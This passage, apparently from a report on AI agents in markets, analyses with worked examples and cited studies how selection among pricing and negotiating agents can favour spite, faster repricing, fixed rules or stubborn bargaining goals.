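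An agent can be hard to beat without earning much. In this example the imitator earns 1,875 a round from then on, but it would have earned 2,500 against a patient opponent that cared only about its own profit, because such an opponent would have stayed at 50. An imitator charges high prices only as long as nobody undercuts it, and it doesn't raise its price again when a rival does. If a firm compares agents by rank within one market, an imitator may look like a good agent.

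### One firm's records and a vendor's shared records

Whether learning leads to spite can depend on whose results the learner compares. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, tested this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate rules, copies the successful ones, mixes them and makes random changes. Firms ended up at the Walrasian outcome when they all shared one pool and at the Nash equilibrium when each had its own.

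The three-firm market shows why. Suppose all three firms produce 30, and then one raises its output to 35. In that firm's own records, 30 earned 900 and 35 earned 875, so it goes back to 30. But in the shared records for that period, 30 earned 750 and 35 earned 875, so firms that learn from them will produce 35. The lower price reduces all three firms' profits, so it makes 35 look worse than 30 in the firm's own records but not in the shared ones.

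Researchers have disputed how general the contrast is. In 1994 Jasmina Arifovic found that both kinds of learning led to the Walrasian outcome. According to Vallee and Yildizoglu's *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (2007), Arifovic and Maschek objected in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (2006) that Vriend's result depended on details of his algorithm and on the firms' costs. Vallee and Yildizoglu's own analysis partly supports Vriend. They conclude that firms that learn from a shared pool can't settle at the Nash equilibrium, while firms that learn alone can, under certain conditions.

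One condition is that the firm has to notice its own effect on the price. Suppose it produced 30 units last week, sold them at a price of 30, and calculates what 40 units would have earned. At last week's price they would have earned 1,200, but the extra output would have lowered the price to 20 and the profit to 800. A firm that makes this mistake will increase its output even though it uses only its own records.

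Firms that retrain their own pricing agents are like Vriend's firms with separate pools. A vendor with many clients has a shared pool, but can use it in several ways. Suppose the vendor has clients in many copies of the two-seller market.

| What the vendor or firm compares | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Two clients in the same market, copying the one that earned more | 25 | 1,875 |
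| One firm's results at different prices | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| Clients in different markets, each with a rival that isn't a client | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| Whole markets, where both sellers are clients and charge the same price | 50 | 2,500 |

The same vendor could therefore push prices below the Nash level or up to the monopoly level without intending to, depending on how it sets up its tests. If it tries one price in each city and every seller in the city is a client, the test will favour the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit.

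A vendor could also produce spite by cleaning its data. To remove noise that affects all sellers in a market alike, an analyst might subtract each market's average profit from every client's result. The resulting score is proportional to relative payoff, so it rises when a client's rivals in the same market do badly. An agent that learns from these scores in the two-seller market will move to 25, even if nobody told it to care about rivals. Adjusting for the date and the weather instead would avoid the problem.

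The same can happen inside a firm. If a chain owns two stores in one town and tells the less profitable store to copy the other's price, both will end up charging 25. Their joint profit will be 3,750, compared with 5,000 if both charged 50.

### Prices that rivals can see and profits that they can't

For copying to make deployed agents spiteful, a market needs three things:

- Each seller has only a few close rivals.
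- Firms can see how much their rivals earn.
- Firms choose agents by rank within their own market, and don't just compare an agent's profit with what the firm earned before.

Online sellers often have few close rivals. A shopper who wants a particular kind of headphones may compare only three or four brands, and with four sellers, the formula for n sellers gives a stable price of 30, which is 10% below the Nash price. But many online sellers offer the same product and compete for the Buy Box. Profit-maximising sellers would then already undercut one another to somewhere near cost, so spite could lower prices only a little further.

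The main obstacle to copying the most profitable seller is that firms can look up a competitor's price but not its profit. They have to guess who is most profitable, perhaps from the number of reviews or a bestseller list, which measure sales instead. In the two-seller market, the cheaper seller always sells more units, so firms that copied whichever seller sold more would adopt every price cut. The price would fall below 25 until it reached some floor that staff had set. A shopper or a regulator might take this for spite, although the firms would have confused sales with profit.

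A vendor can often see what its clients sell, and sometimes their costs, so it is a more likely source of genuine spite than sellers who watch one another from outside. But a vendor has little reason to compare clients only within one market unless its dashboard shows a measure such as a client's lead over the market average.

Firms sometimes choose by rank, for example when they pay managers for beating competitors or buy software that promises to beat the market. The session in which only the higher earner got paid suggests that such incentives alone can produce spiteful pricing, and a firm would need only an estimate of its rivals' profits to apply them. A firm without these incentives is more likely to rely on its own accounts, which would eventually lead it away from a spiteful price, but perhaps not soon. In the two-seller market, a seller pricing at 25 can raise its profit by about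 4% by moving to 31.25. At the noise level used earlier, the firm would need about 90 store-weeks at each price to be reasonably sure of detecting that gain.

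## Does competition favour faster and more sophisticated pricing agents?

The fastest pricing agents need not take over, because two sellers can both earn more when one of them reprices slowly. Repricing often can still be an advantage, since an agent that reprices every Sunday can't respond to a rival's Tuesday price cut until the following Sunday, however well it learns.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019, but don't reveal which retailer is which. Two changed prices at any hour of the week. One changed them once a day, between 3 and 6 in the morning, and the other two changed them weekly, just after midnight on Sundays. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about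 30% more.

The fast retailers also seemed to watch the slow ones. When a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the fastest retailer made about 0.8 extra changes to its own price for that product over the next three days, compared with an average of 5.7.

### A weekly seller and a fast one

The two-seller market shows why a difference in speed can raise both sellers' profits. Suppose seller 1 reprices once a week and seller 2 can reprice at any moment. Seller 2 then always charges its best reply, 25 + p₁/4. Seller 1 can allow for this reply when it works out its own sales:

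q₁ = 100 − 2p₁ + (25 + p₁/4) = 125 − 1.75p₁.

Seller 1 used to lose two customers for each unit it added to its price. Now it loses only 1.75, because seller 2 raises its own price by a quarter as much. Seller 1's profit therefore peaks at a higher price, 125/3.5 = 35.7, and seller 2 responds by charging 33.9.

| Seller 1 reprices | Seller 2 reprices | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Weekly | 33.3 and 33.3 | 2,222 and 2,222 |
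| Weekly | At any moment | 35.7 and 33.9 | 2,232 and 2,302 |
| At any moment | At any moment | 33.3 and 33.3 | 2,222 and 2,222 |

Both sellers gain, but the fast one gains eight times as much. Once seller 2 has settled on 33.9, seller 1 would like to cut its own price to 33.5. Being slow lets it hold its price, because it can't make the cut before Sunday, and seller 2 would respond to any change it made then.

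The effect shrinks if the fast seller takes time to reply. Brown and MacKay found that the fast retailers responded to a Sunday price change within two or three days. If seller 2 took three days and customers arrived evenly through the week, the prices would be 34.7 and 33.7.

Firms that think ahead will choose different speeds. If both sellers reprice weekly, either can gain 80 a round by switching to fast software. If both are fast, either can gain 10 by going back to weekly repricing. In Brown and MacKay's own example, where the products are closer substitutes, a firm would give up as much as 21% of its profit to become the faster seller and 8% to become the slower one.

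Selection can also settle on a mixture of fast and slow sellers. Suppose sellers meet at random in many two-seller markets, and firms copy whichever type earns more on average. Fast sellers spread until they make up about 89% of the population, when both types earn about 2,231. About four in five markets then have two fast sellers, who charge the Nash price, and nearly all the rest have one fast and one slow seller.

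This mixture disappears if firms copy the higher earner in their own market. The weekly seller sees its rival earning 2,302, so it buys the same software, and both firms' earnings fall to 2,222. They now earn the same amount, so a firm that judges by rank has no reason to switch back.

Noise in profits also favours faster pricing. If a store's weekly profit varies by 10%, as before, a firm needs about 120 store-weeks at each speed to detect the gain from becoming the fast seller, but nearly 8,000 to detect the gain from becoming the slow one.

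Brown and MacKay did not find that almost all large retailers are fast, although we would then expect them to be. They suggest that faster repricing needs new systems for collecting data, and that it can clash with a retailer's marketing or make its stock harder to manage. Some retailers may still depend on systems designed for physical shops. Retailers can also become faster through takeovers. When Walmart bought Jet.com in 2016, news reports stressed that it would get Jet.com's pricing technology.

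The 30% price gap is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Brown and MacKay fitted a model of the five retailers to their prices and rough estimates of their market shares. In the model, differences in speed raise average prices by about 5% and the fastest retailer's profit by 22%, while the weekly retailers gain about 4%. But the model also allows the retailers' customers to differ. If all five repriced simultaneously in the model, the two weekly retailers would still charge 32% and 36% more than the fastest one. The modelled gap therefore comes from differences in demand, and differences in speed slightly narrow it.

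### Choosing a learning rate

A firm can also choose its agent's learning rate, which sets how far the agent moves each time it learns something. In the model by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, each agent charges either a high or a low price and gradually shifts towards whichever earns more. Both agents always end up at the low price, so a firm's choice of learning rate affects only the discounted profit it makes on the way.

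In their numerical example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low one. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other earns −3. Against a high-price rival, switching to the low price gains a firm 1 (from 8 to 9). Against a low-price rival, it gains 2 (from −3 to −1). An agent therefore comes down faster when its rival has already come down. If y is the chance that the rival charges the high price and γ is the agent's learning rate, the agent's own chance of charging the high price falls at the rate

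(γ/2) × (2 − y).

This is 0.55γ when y is 0.9, and γ when y reaches zero. A firm that speeds up its own agent gains by undercutting sooner, but doing so also speeds up its rival's agent, which ends the period of high prices.

If both agents start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm's best learning rate is about 0.91. When the rival also chooses its best rate, the two rates settle at about 0.48 each. The agents then take about 2.5 units of time to reach the low price, compared with 1.2 if both had a learning rate of 1, and each firm's discounted profit is about 4.3 instead of 2.5.

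Economists call prices *strategic complements* when a lower price from one seller gives the other more reason to lower its own, as in this example. Prices are *strategic substitutes* when a seller gains more by undercutting a high-price rival than a low-price one. In that case, an agent that lowers its price quickly slows its rival's price cuts, so speed has two advantages and no disadvantage. Each firm wants a higher learning rate whatever the other chooses. No equilibrium exists unless something caps the rate, in which case both firms choose the maximum.

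Prices in the two-seller market are strategic complements. If the sellers can charge only 33.3 or 50, the lower price gains a seller 278 against a rival at 50 and 556 against a rival at 33.3. But Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that a second condition must also hold for sellers to prefer slow learning. A firm already charging the low price must lose a lot when its rival lowers its price too. In their example it loses 10, five times the gain of 2 from matching a low-price rival. In the two-seller market the loss and the gain are both 556, but their formula would require the loss to be at least about 3.7 times the gain. Both sellers should therefore prefer fast agents, which agrees with the earlier table, where the fast agent earned more against either kind of rival.

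Even where slow learning is an equilibrium, firms that copy a direct rival won't reach it. In any market of this kind, the agent less likely to charge the high price earns more than its rival. If two agents start out equally likely to charge it, the faster learner earns more until both reach the low price. A firm that copies the higher earner will therefore always copy the faster learner.

Whether firms choose slow learning also depends on how patient they are and where prices start. The equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the rate at which firms discount future profit, so a firm that replaces its agent every quarter has less reason to choose a slow one. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues add that firms always prefer faster learning once prices are near a stable equilibrium. A slow agent helps its owner mainly when prices start well above the competitive level, for example just after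 a second seller enters a monopolist's market.

How readily an agent explores can also matter. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies agents that form and test beliefs about their rivals. They sometimes explore by abandoning a belief that fits the evidence, and do so more often when they earn less. In the long run, the market spends nearly all its time at outcomes that suit the agent most likely to disturb them. A designer can therefore shift the market in its favour by making its agent explore more readily at any given level of earnings. This result holds in the limit as exploration becomes very rare, so a firm might replace its agent long before seeing any benefit.

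### Rules that answer a rival's price

So far, a faster agent has simply charged its best reply more often. A firm can sometimes do better by giving its agent a different rule and leaving it alone. Suppose each seller in the two-seller market uses the rule

price = 10 + (7/9) × rival's price.

Prices then settle at 45, and each seller earns 2,475. If seller 1 charged some other price p₁, seller 2's rule would move its price too, and seller 1 would earn

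p₁(100 − 2p₁ + 10 + 7p₁/9) = p₁(110 − 11p₁/9),

which is greatest at p₁ = 45. Neither seller gains by changing its price, although neither rule involves any learning or memory. Brown and MacKay prove that simple rules like these can support almost any pair of prices when both sellers' agents respond very quickly. They also show that if both firms use the best-reply rule, either can gain by dropping it. In the two-seller market, a firm facing a best-reply agent should simply charge 35.7.

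The rule that supports a price of 45 is a Nash equilibrium but not an evolutionarily stable strategy. An agent that always charges 45 earns 2,475 against the rule, as much as the rule earns against itself. Firms could gradually replace the rule with this simpler agent without noticing any difference. Once enough of them had done so, an agent that undercut to 36.25 would earn 2,628 against each of them, and the high price would collapse.

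Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, reach a conclusion more favourable to sellers. Their firms can revise their pricing rules only occasionally, and between revisions the rules respond almost instantly. Suppose the only prices are 33.3 and 50, and seller 1 always charges 33.3. Seller 2 loses nothing by switching to a rule that matches seller 1's price, since both still charge 33.3 and earn 2,222 each. When seller 1 next revises its rule, it can see that seller 2 would match a price of 50, so it switches to matching too and opens at 50. Each then earns 2,500. For standard kinds of demand, Lamba and Zhuk show that markets with two possible prices must end up at the monopoly price. With more prices, both sellers still earn more than at the Nash equilibrium.

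Seller 2's first move makes sense only if it expects seller 1 to notice and respond. Firms that copy whatever has earned more so far have no reason to make that move, because a matching rule earns the same 2,222 as a fixed price of 33.3. They might still adopt matching by accident.

### Simple rules against learning agents

A simple rule can even earn more than a learning agent. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, simulated a seller whose rival uses Q-learning, the trial-and-error method in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. The seller earned more by always undercutting the rival's last price by one step than by also using Q-learning.

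Wang and colleagues explain that two Q-learning agents make learning harder for each other because each faces a rival that keeps changing. A learner facing a fixed rule can work out the best response to it. If the rule always charges slightly less than the learner, the learner gains nothing by cutting its price, so it ends up near the monopoly price, with the rule's price just below.

Suppose the rule in the two-seller market is to charge 1 less than the rival's last price. A learner facing this rule earns the most, 2,450, by charging 49.5. The rule then charges 48.5 and earns 2,546. If two learners reached the average gain that Calvano and colleagues found, each would earn 2,444. Two sellers using the undercutting rule would cut prices until they reached the floor their staff had set. With a floor of 25, each would earn 1,875.

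| Agent | Rival | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutting rule | Learner | 2,546 |
| Learner | Undercutting rule | 2,450 |
| Learner | Learner | 2,444 |
| Undercutting rule | Undercutting rule | 1,875 |

The undercutting rule and the learner each do best when nearly all other sellers are of the other type. If sellers meet at random and firms copy the type with the higher average profit, the two types earn equal profits when about 15% of sellers use the rule. The exact share depends on the floor, but simple rules would survive alongside learners.

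Real markets seem to be on the other side of that balance, since simple rules are still far more common than learning agents. Wang and colleagues note that Amazon, eBay and other marketplaces offer simple rules free. In the example, learning agents should then be spreading. Some evidence suggests that they can be profitable. Researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba reported significantly higher profits from reinforcement learning than from expert manual pricing across thousands of products, although we can't tell from this how it would compare with a free repricer.

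Wang and colleagues also estimated demand from clicks and purchases on a large e-commerce platform and simulated five different sellers competing for those customers. Switching one of them from a learning agent to a simple rule raised its profit by about 9%. They got similar results when they varied the rule, the learning method and the number of sellers. In their theoretical analysis, the rule has the advantage only if the learner gives enough weight to future profit, because an impatient learner would prefer to undercut now.

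The learner that makes the undercutting rule successful is also easy to exploit. In the simulations, it ended up charging the monopoly price of 50 no matter what the rule-based agent did. A firm that noticed this could replace its undercutting rule with a price of 37.5, the best reply to 50. The firm would then earn 2,812 and leave the learner with 1,875 until the learner adapted or its owner stepped in. If the owner had frozen the learner after training, this could last a whole retraining cycle.

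### Better information can win and still lower profits

Asker and colleagues found that better-informed agents brought prices down to just above cost, but they compared markets where both sellers learn in the same way. That doesn't show which kind of agent would win if the two competed, though their example market gives a good idea. Each unit costs the seller 2, customers buy from the cheaper seller, and nobody pays more than 10.

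Suppose two agents that learn only from their own results are stuck at a price of 8. With total sales of one unit per period, they share the customers and each earns 3. If one firm switches to an agent that can calculate the profit from other prices, the new agent will charge 7.9, take every customer and earn 5.9. The other agent now earns nothing at 8 and starts to try lower prices. Both prices would probably end up close to cost.

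The better-informed agent would therefore win the first comparison, and firms would copy it, but if the whole market used such agents, they would earn almost nothing. The fast agents that started at a price of 50 led to the same result.

The advantage of better information depends on the market, too. Asker and colleagues found that in a market with five sellers, agents that cared only about current profit rarely settled above the competitive price, even when they learned only from their own results. A firm in that market would have little to gain from a better-informed agent. When agents also valued future profits, better-informed agents kept prices above the Nash level, but well below the prices that less informed agents reached.

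### What tournaments show

In 2017, the organisers of a pricing conference invited researchers to enter algorithms in a contest, and *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues, 2018) describes the results. Eight teams took part, with methods that ranged from regression and machine learning to simple rules. Each algorithm received every rival's price but only its own sales, and started with almost no information about demand. Each of the 5,000 simulations had a two-seller market for each of the 28 pairs of algorithms and one market with all eight, and every market ran for 1,000 periods.

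No algorithm was best in every setting. Algorithms that fitted a straight line to demand did very well against one rival and poorly against seven. The ones that earned the most revenue relied heavily on customers who care about price, so they were vulnerable when competition increased, while others earned revenue from a wider range of customers.

One algorithm was very hard to beat although it had only 11 lines of code, compared with 1,010 for the longest. It charged the lowest price it had seen in the previous period, unless that price was unusually low compared with the last 30 periods, in which case it used a floor instead. Without a floor, two sellers who follow each other can drag prices down together. The floor also protects the algorithm from a rival that is trying out prices near zero.

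Two features of the contest may have helped this algorithm. Demand never changed during a market, so the algorithms that kept experimenting gave up revenue for information they didn't need. A shop whose customers change with the season would benefit more from experiments. The organisers also ranked entrants by their share of total revenue, which an algorithm can raise by reducing its rivals' revenue. One team designed its algorithm to maximise revenue relative to the competition, the same goal that led to spite in the two-seller market.

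The contest had no stage in which agents could copy successful algorithms, so it can't show which algorithms would survive as the field changed. *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games* (Airiau, Saha and Sen, 2007) included such a stage, though not for pricing. Its agents played 57 two-player games with two choices per player, which cover all the basic kinds of conflict in games of that size. After each generation, agents could switch to algorithms that had scored well, and they were more likely to pick the better of two when the gap in scores was large.

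*Fictitious play* performed best when every algorithm played every other. It counts how often the rival has made each choice and plays the best reply to those frequencies. An agent that always played its Nash strategy came sixth, behind one that gave the best reply to the rival's last move. Airiau and colleagues conclude that learning agents do better than agents with fixed equilibrium strategies when opponents are varied.

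Copying the rival's last move, by contrast, beat only random play. The same kind of rule did well in the pricing contest, where matching a rival's price cuts prevents the rival from taking all the customers, but in other games matching may be the wrong response. A pricing agent plays much the same kind of game repeatedly, so a rule that suits that game can survive even if it would do badly elsewhere.

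The length of each contest also mattered. Fictitious play reliably came first only when the agents played each game more than about 200 times. Airiau and colleagues note that long contests favour learners because their early mistakes count for less. At one price change a day, 200 rounds take more than six months, so a firm that compares agents after a month may choose a fixed rule that a learner would later have overtaken.

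A firm can also choose the wrong agent by testing it against the wrong rivals. An agent that wins against a single competitor may do badly in a marketplace with seven. Similarly, the rules that did well in Dixon and colleagues' tournament of 19,702 rules did worse once the weak opponents had disappeared. A vendor that tests a new agent against its old ones learns which is better in a market made up of its own products, which may differ from the market the agent will enter.

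### German petrol stations

Some of the best field evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred which stations had adopted the software and compared their margins with other stations' margins. Their main result, as quoted by Lamba and Zhuk, is that adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. Asker and colleagues put the increase at up to 38%.

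The theory of repricing speeds predicts the reverse. If software mainly made stations reprice faster, profits should rise when one station adopts it and return to the Nash level when both do. Brown and MacKay suggest that the stations' software may have led to collusion, or that both stations may have benefited from committing to rules that respond to each other's prices, like the rules that supported a price of 45. The study can't show which ways of learning were involved, because the economists inferred adoption and didn't observe the software itself.

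Pricing software that pays only when a rival also has it is unlikely to spread from a few scattered adopters, unlike software that pays when it is rare. Suppose the software costs a station 5% of its margin and raises the margin by 38%, but only if the neighbouring station has it too. If stations are paired at random, adoption pays on average only when more than about 13% of other stations already have the software. Below that share, firms that compare results will keep dropping it. A vendor could still get past this threshold by signing up several stations in the same town at once, or by persuading a chain to install the software everywhere.

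Even then, the owners would have to be patient, because margins began to rise only about a year after both neighbours had adopted the software. An owner who reviewed it after three months would have seen the cost but no benefit.

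## Would competition among vendors favour stubborn negotiating agents?

A stubborn agent can earn more than a flexible one if the other side gives way to it. *Stubbornness* means holding to a demand or price when changing it would earn more in the short run. The weekly seller in the last section held its price because it couldn't change it before Sunday, and its fast rival charged more as a result. A negotiating agent can get a similar advantage from its goal. If the goal makes a supplier's agent act as though it has a better offer elsewhere, a buyer that believes this has to pay more.

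Economists study such cases with the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Here selection acts on goals, whereas in ordinary evolutionary models it acts on choices, such as a price of 33.3. Each agent pursues its own goal as well as it can and adjusts to whoever it faces, and the goals that earn the most actual profit become more common. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) traces the approach to a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari.

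### Why a slightly wrong goal can pay

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) proved in *What to Maximize if You Must* that in almost every game, almost any distortion of a player's goal benefits that player at some strength. A distortion makes the player pursue something besides its own payoff, such as fairness, spite or the other player's welfare.

As with managers rewarded for something other than profit, the gain comes from the rival's reaction. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge the Nash price of 33.3, and one then starts using an agent slightly biased towards high prices, which charges 34.3. If the rival kept its price at 33.3, the seller would lose about 2 in profit. But the rival's best reply is to raise its own price by 0.25, which adds about 8.6 to the seller's profit and more than covers the loss. If the agent raises its price by only half as much, the loss falls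 to a quarter (0.5), while the gain falls only to about half (4.2). A small enough distortion is therefore profitable as long as the rival reacts to it at all.

A taste for low prices would lose money on both counts. The theorem allows for this because each distortion can point either way. Concern for a rival's profit, for instance, can be positive or negative, and often only one of the two is profitable. "Almost every game" is also a technical phrase, meaning that a tiny random change in the payoffs would almost certainly turn an exception into an ordinary case. Alger and Weibull give the obvious exception of a game where each player's payoff depends only on its own choice.

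So if players with higher payoffs spread, the population will not settle on pure payoff maximisers. The theorem doesn't determine which distortion will prevail or how strong it will be.

Alger and Weibull describe a model by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth that includes the two-seller market as a special case. In that market, the stable goal gives three-quarters of the weight to the seller's own profit and a quarter to its rival's. Two agents with this goal both charge 37.5 and earn 2,344 each, more than the 2,222 that two profit maximisers each earn. Against a profit maximiser, an agent with this goal earns 2,231 and its rival earns 2,324. The goal can therefore spread if firms compare average profits across many markets, but a firm that compares itself with its direct rival will drop it.

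In the model, competition favours generosity in this market because prices are strategic complements, so a seller gains by being known to want high prices. When choices are strategic substitutes, competition favours spite. Toughness in bargaining can work the same way as spite, because one side's firm stance can make the other back down.

### A bargaining example

People tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, and negotiators tend to think that whatever benefits them is fair. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, asked whether such biases could survive selection. In their model, opponents can see how tough a bargainer is and adjust to it, and the population ends up moderately tough for an important class of bargaining procedures.

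Suppose two agents negotiate over a surplus, such as the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the seller's cost. Both can see the surplus, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Neither has another offer, so both get nothing if the talks fail. But each can claim an outside option, an amount it would get without a deal. If the surplus covers both claims, each agent gets its claim plus half of the remainder. Otherwise there is no deal.

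If an agent claims *a* and its counterpart claims *b*, the chance of a deal is (100 − a − b)/100. When they reach a deal, the remainder averages (100 − a − b)/2. The agent gets half of that plus its claim, or (100 + 3a − b)/4 on average. Its expected gain is therefore

(100 − a − b)(100 + 3a − b) / 400.

| Agent's claim | Counterpart's claim | Deals closed | Agent expects | Counterpart expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
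| 0 | 0 | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| 33.3 | 0 | 67% | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 18.75 | 18.75 |

An honest agent claims nothing, and two honest agents get 25 each on average. Against an honest agent, the best claim is 33.3. An agent that makes this claim loses a third of its deals, but those are the ones with the least to share.

The best reply to a claim of b is (100 − b)/3, so an agent does best to claim less against a tougher counterpart. Against a claim of 33.3, the best claim is 22.2. In equilibrium, both agents claim 25, half the deals fail, and each agent earns 18.75 on average. Together they earn 37.5, compared with 50 if both were honest. The equilibrium claim is also evolutionarily stable, because any other claim earns less against it. A claim above 33.3 is never a best reply, which fits Heifetz and Segev's finding that toughness stays moderate.

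Tough and flexible agents can also coexist. In an example from Alger and Weibull, each of two players can hold out or compromise. If both hold out, each loses 1. If only one does, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. If both compromise, each gains 2. Two flexible players each hold out two-thirds of the time and earn 0.67 on average. But a flexible player compromises when it recognises an opponent that always holds out. In the stable mixture, 10 players in 13 always hold out, and both kinds earn 0.15 on average.

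### When the other side can't see the goal

These results depend on the other side knowing whom it is dealing with. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that tough behaviour survives in one bargaining game where both sides make demands, and can waste almost the whole surplus. In the ultimatum game, where one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it, selection eliminates toughness unless the side making the offer can see that the other has committed itself to rejecting low offers.

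Suppose a buyer's agent offers a supplier's agent a share of 100. A flexible supplier accepts anything and a tough one rejects anything below 30, so a buyer that knows which type it faces offers the flexible supplier 1 and the tough one 30. If buyers can't tell the two apart and tough suppliers are rare, buyers offer everyone 1, and tough suppliers get nothing. Once tough suppliers make up more than about 29% of the population, buyers earn more by offering everyone 30, but then flexible suppliers get 30 too. In this case, tough suppliers never earn more than flexible ones, and they earn less when they are rare.

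This changes if one buyer in ten can recognise each supplier's type. A tough supplier then earns 3 per negotiation on average while it is rare, and a flexible one earns 1.

Konrad and Morath (2016) found that toughness can survive even with incomplete information. In their take-it-or-leave-it game, the stable responders turn down offers that are better than no deal, and fewer trades go through than standard theory predicts. A responder who turns down 10 out of 100 loses 10, while the proposer loses 90, so selection by rank could favour refusing for the same reason it favours spite.

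Alger and Weibull conclude in their survey that selection favours plain self-interest when goals are private and rare newcomers almost never meet each other in a large population. When goals are visible, selection destabilises self-interest in virtually all games. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel worked through an example in which players see each other's goals only some of the time, or with errors, and distorted goals still survived for almost all values of the model's parameters.

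Deployed agents fall somewhere between these cases. As with pricing agents, the other side has to infer the agent's goal before the agent is next replaced. But a buyer's agent that negotiates with thousands of suppliers under the same settings gives them plenty of evidence if they share what they see. Suppliers have little reason to believe an agent that only says it won't go higher, since a flexible agent could say the same. A limit that the agent's software can't exceed is more convincing, if suppliers can find out about it.

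### Simple agents against agents with goals

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, argues that the indirect approach leaves out simpler competitors because it assumes that every agent works out a best reply to the other's goal. An agent could instead ignore the other side's goal and always do the same thing, which would also protect it from opponents that exploit agents willing to adjust.

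The generous agents that charge 37.5 in the two-seller market are vulnerable in the same way as the pricing rule that supported a price of 45. An agent with a fixed price of 37.5 earns as much against them as they do. If working out best replies adds any running cost, such as for computing time, the fixed-price agent is cheaper to run and takes over. Undercutting then brings the price down to 33.3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove more generally that, with complexity costs, the only evolutionarily stable strategy in a single game is to always play its Nash equilibrium action.

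Their objection is weaker against stubbornness than against generosity. In the bargaining example, the claim of 25 is the equilibrium, and an agent can repeat it without a model of its counterpart. DiGiovanni and colleagues also cite a bargaining game studied by Abreu and Sethi in which simple fixed strategies survive if being rational carries even a tiny payoff penalty.

The result also changes when agents play many different games. A fixed strategy needs a separate number for each game, whereas an agent with a goal can work out what to do. DiGiovanni and colleagues ran simulations in which each of these numbers carried a penalty. When the penalty was large enough, altruistic or spiteful goals returned, and their strength depended on the mixture of games. Similarly, a vendor whose agent negotiates for office chairs, freight and software licences could work out the best claim for each kind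 of contract, but it is easier to write one prompt that tells an LLM to be firm, and that prompt will make the agent firm in every negotiation.

### What sells licences

A vendor's agents spread when firms buy and renew them, so which agents spread depends largely on how customers judge a negotiator. Customers can easily track the share of talks that end in a deal, the total saved and the saving per closed deal. The next table shows which claim does best on each measure in the bargaining example, if the other side is honest.

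| Customers judge agents by | Best claim | Deals closed | Gain per closed deal | Gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of talks that end in a deal | 0 | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| Total gain | 33.3 | 67% | 50 | 33.3 |
| Gain per closed deal | As high as possible, e.g. 90 | 10% | 92.5 | 9.25 |

Counting closed deals again favours agents that concede too easily, but measuring the gain per closed deal favours agents that hardly ever close one.

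A vendor may also sell to both sides of a negotiation. Suppose one vendor supplies every firm, and firms without an agent negotiate honestly. A firm will pay at most the difference between its expected gain with the agent and without it. An agent that claims nothing would leave both firms with 25, but the vendor couldn't charge for it because it adds nothing. If the agent claims 20, each firm expects 21 when both sides use it, and a firm that gave it up would expect 16. The licence is therefore worth 5 per negotiation, and no other claim makes it worth more. If the vendor charges the full 5, each firm is left with 16, compared with 25 before anyone bought an agent.

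If several vendors compete, each firm can choose the claim that earns it the most against the agents it meets, and firms end up claiming 25. The share of deals that succeed then falls from 60% to 50%. In this example, competition among vendors makes agents more stubborn than a single vendor would. Firms may still prefer competition, because it should also lower the licence fee, and each firm now expects 18.75 before paying that fee.

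A single vendor could make honest agents profitable by charging for each closed deal, or by taking a percentage of both sides' gains. But if firms can easily switch vendors, a competitor could break up this arrangement by offering a firm an agent that claims 33.3.

### Warm and dominant prompts

The largest test of negotiating styles so far is a competition run by researchers at MIT in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 people wrote prompts for LLM negotiators. Every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a flat rental and a job offer. The rental and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. Including the preliminary round, there were 180,098 negotiations.

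An LLM scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on the agent's own interests). An agent could be high on both, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the effect of each separately.

| Measure | Warmth | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often |
| Share of the surplus in the price negotiation, counting failed talks | Higher | Higher |
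| Points in the other negotiations, counting failed talks | Higher | No clear effect |
| Points in the other negotiations, successful talks only | Lower | Higher |
| Other side's satisfaction | Higher | No clear effect |

Warm agents got worse terms in the deals they closed but did better overall because they closed more of them. Dominant agents got better terms but talked for longer and reached more impasses. A firm that looked only at its signed contracts would choose dominant agents, while one that also counted failed talks would often choose warm ones. Even with failed talks included, dominance helped in the price negotiation, which is the closest to the bargaining example.

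These results are correlations, since the participants chose their own prompts, and people who write warm prompts may also be better at writing prompts. All the agents ran on the same model. They had no memory of earlier meetings, so they had no reputation to gain or lose.

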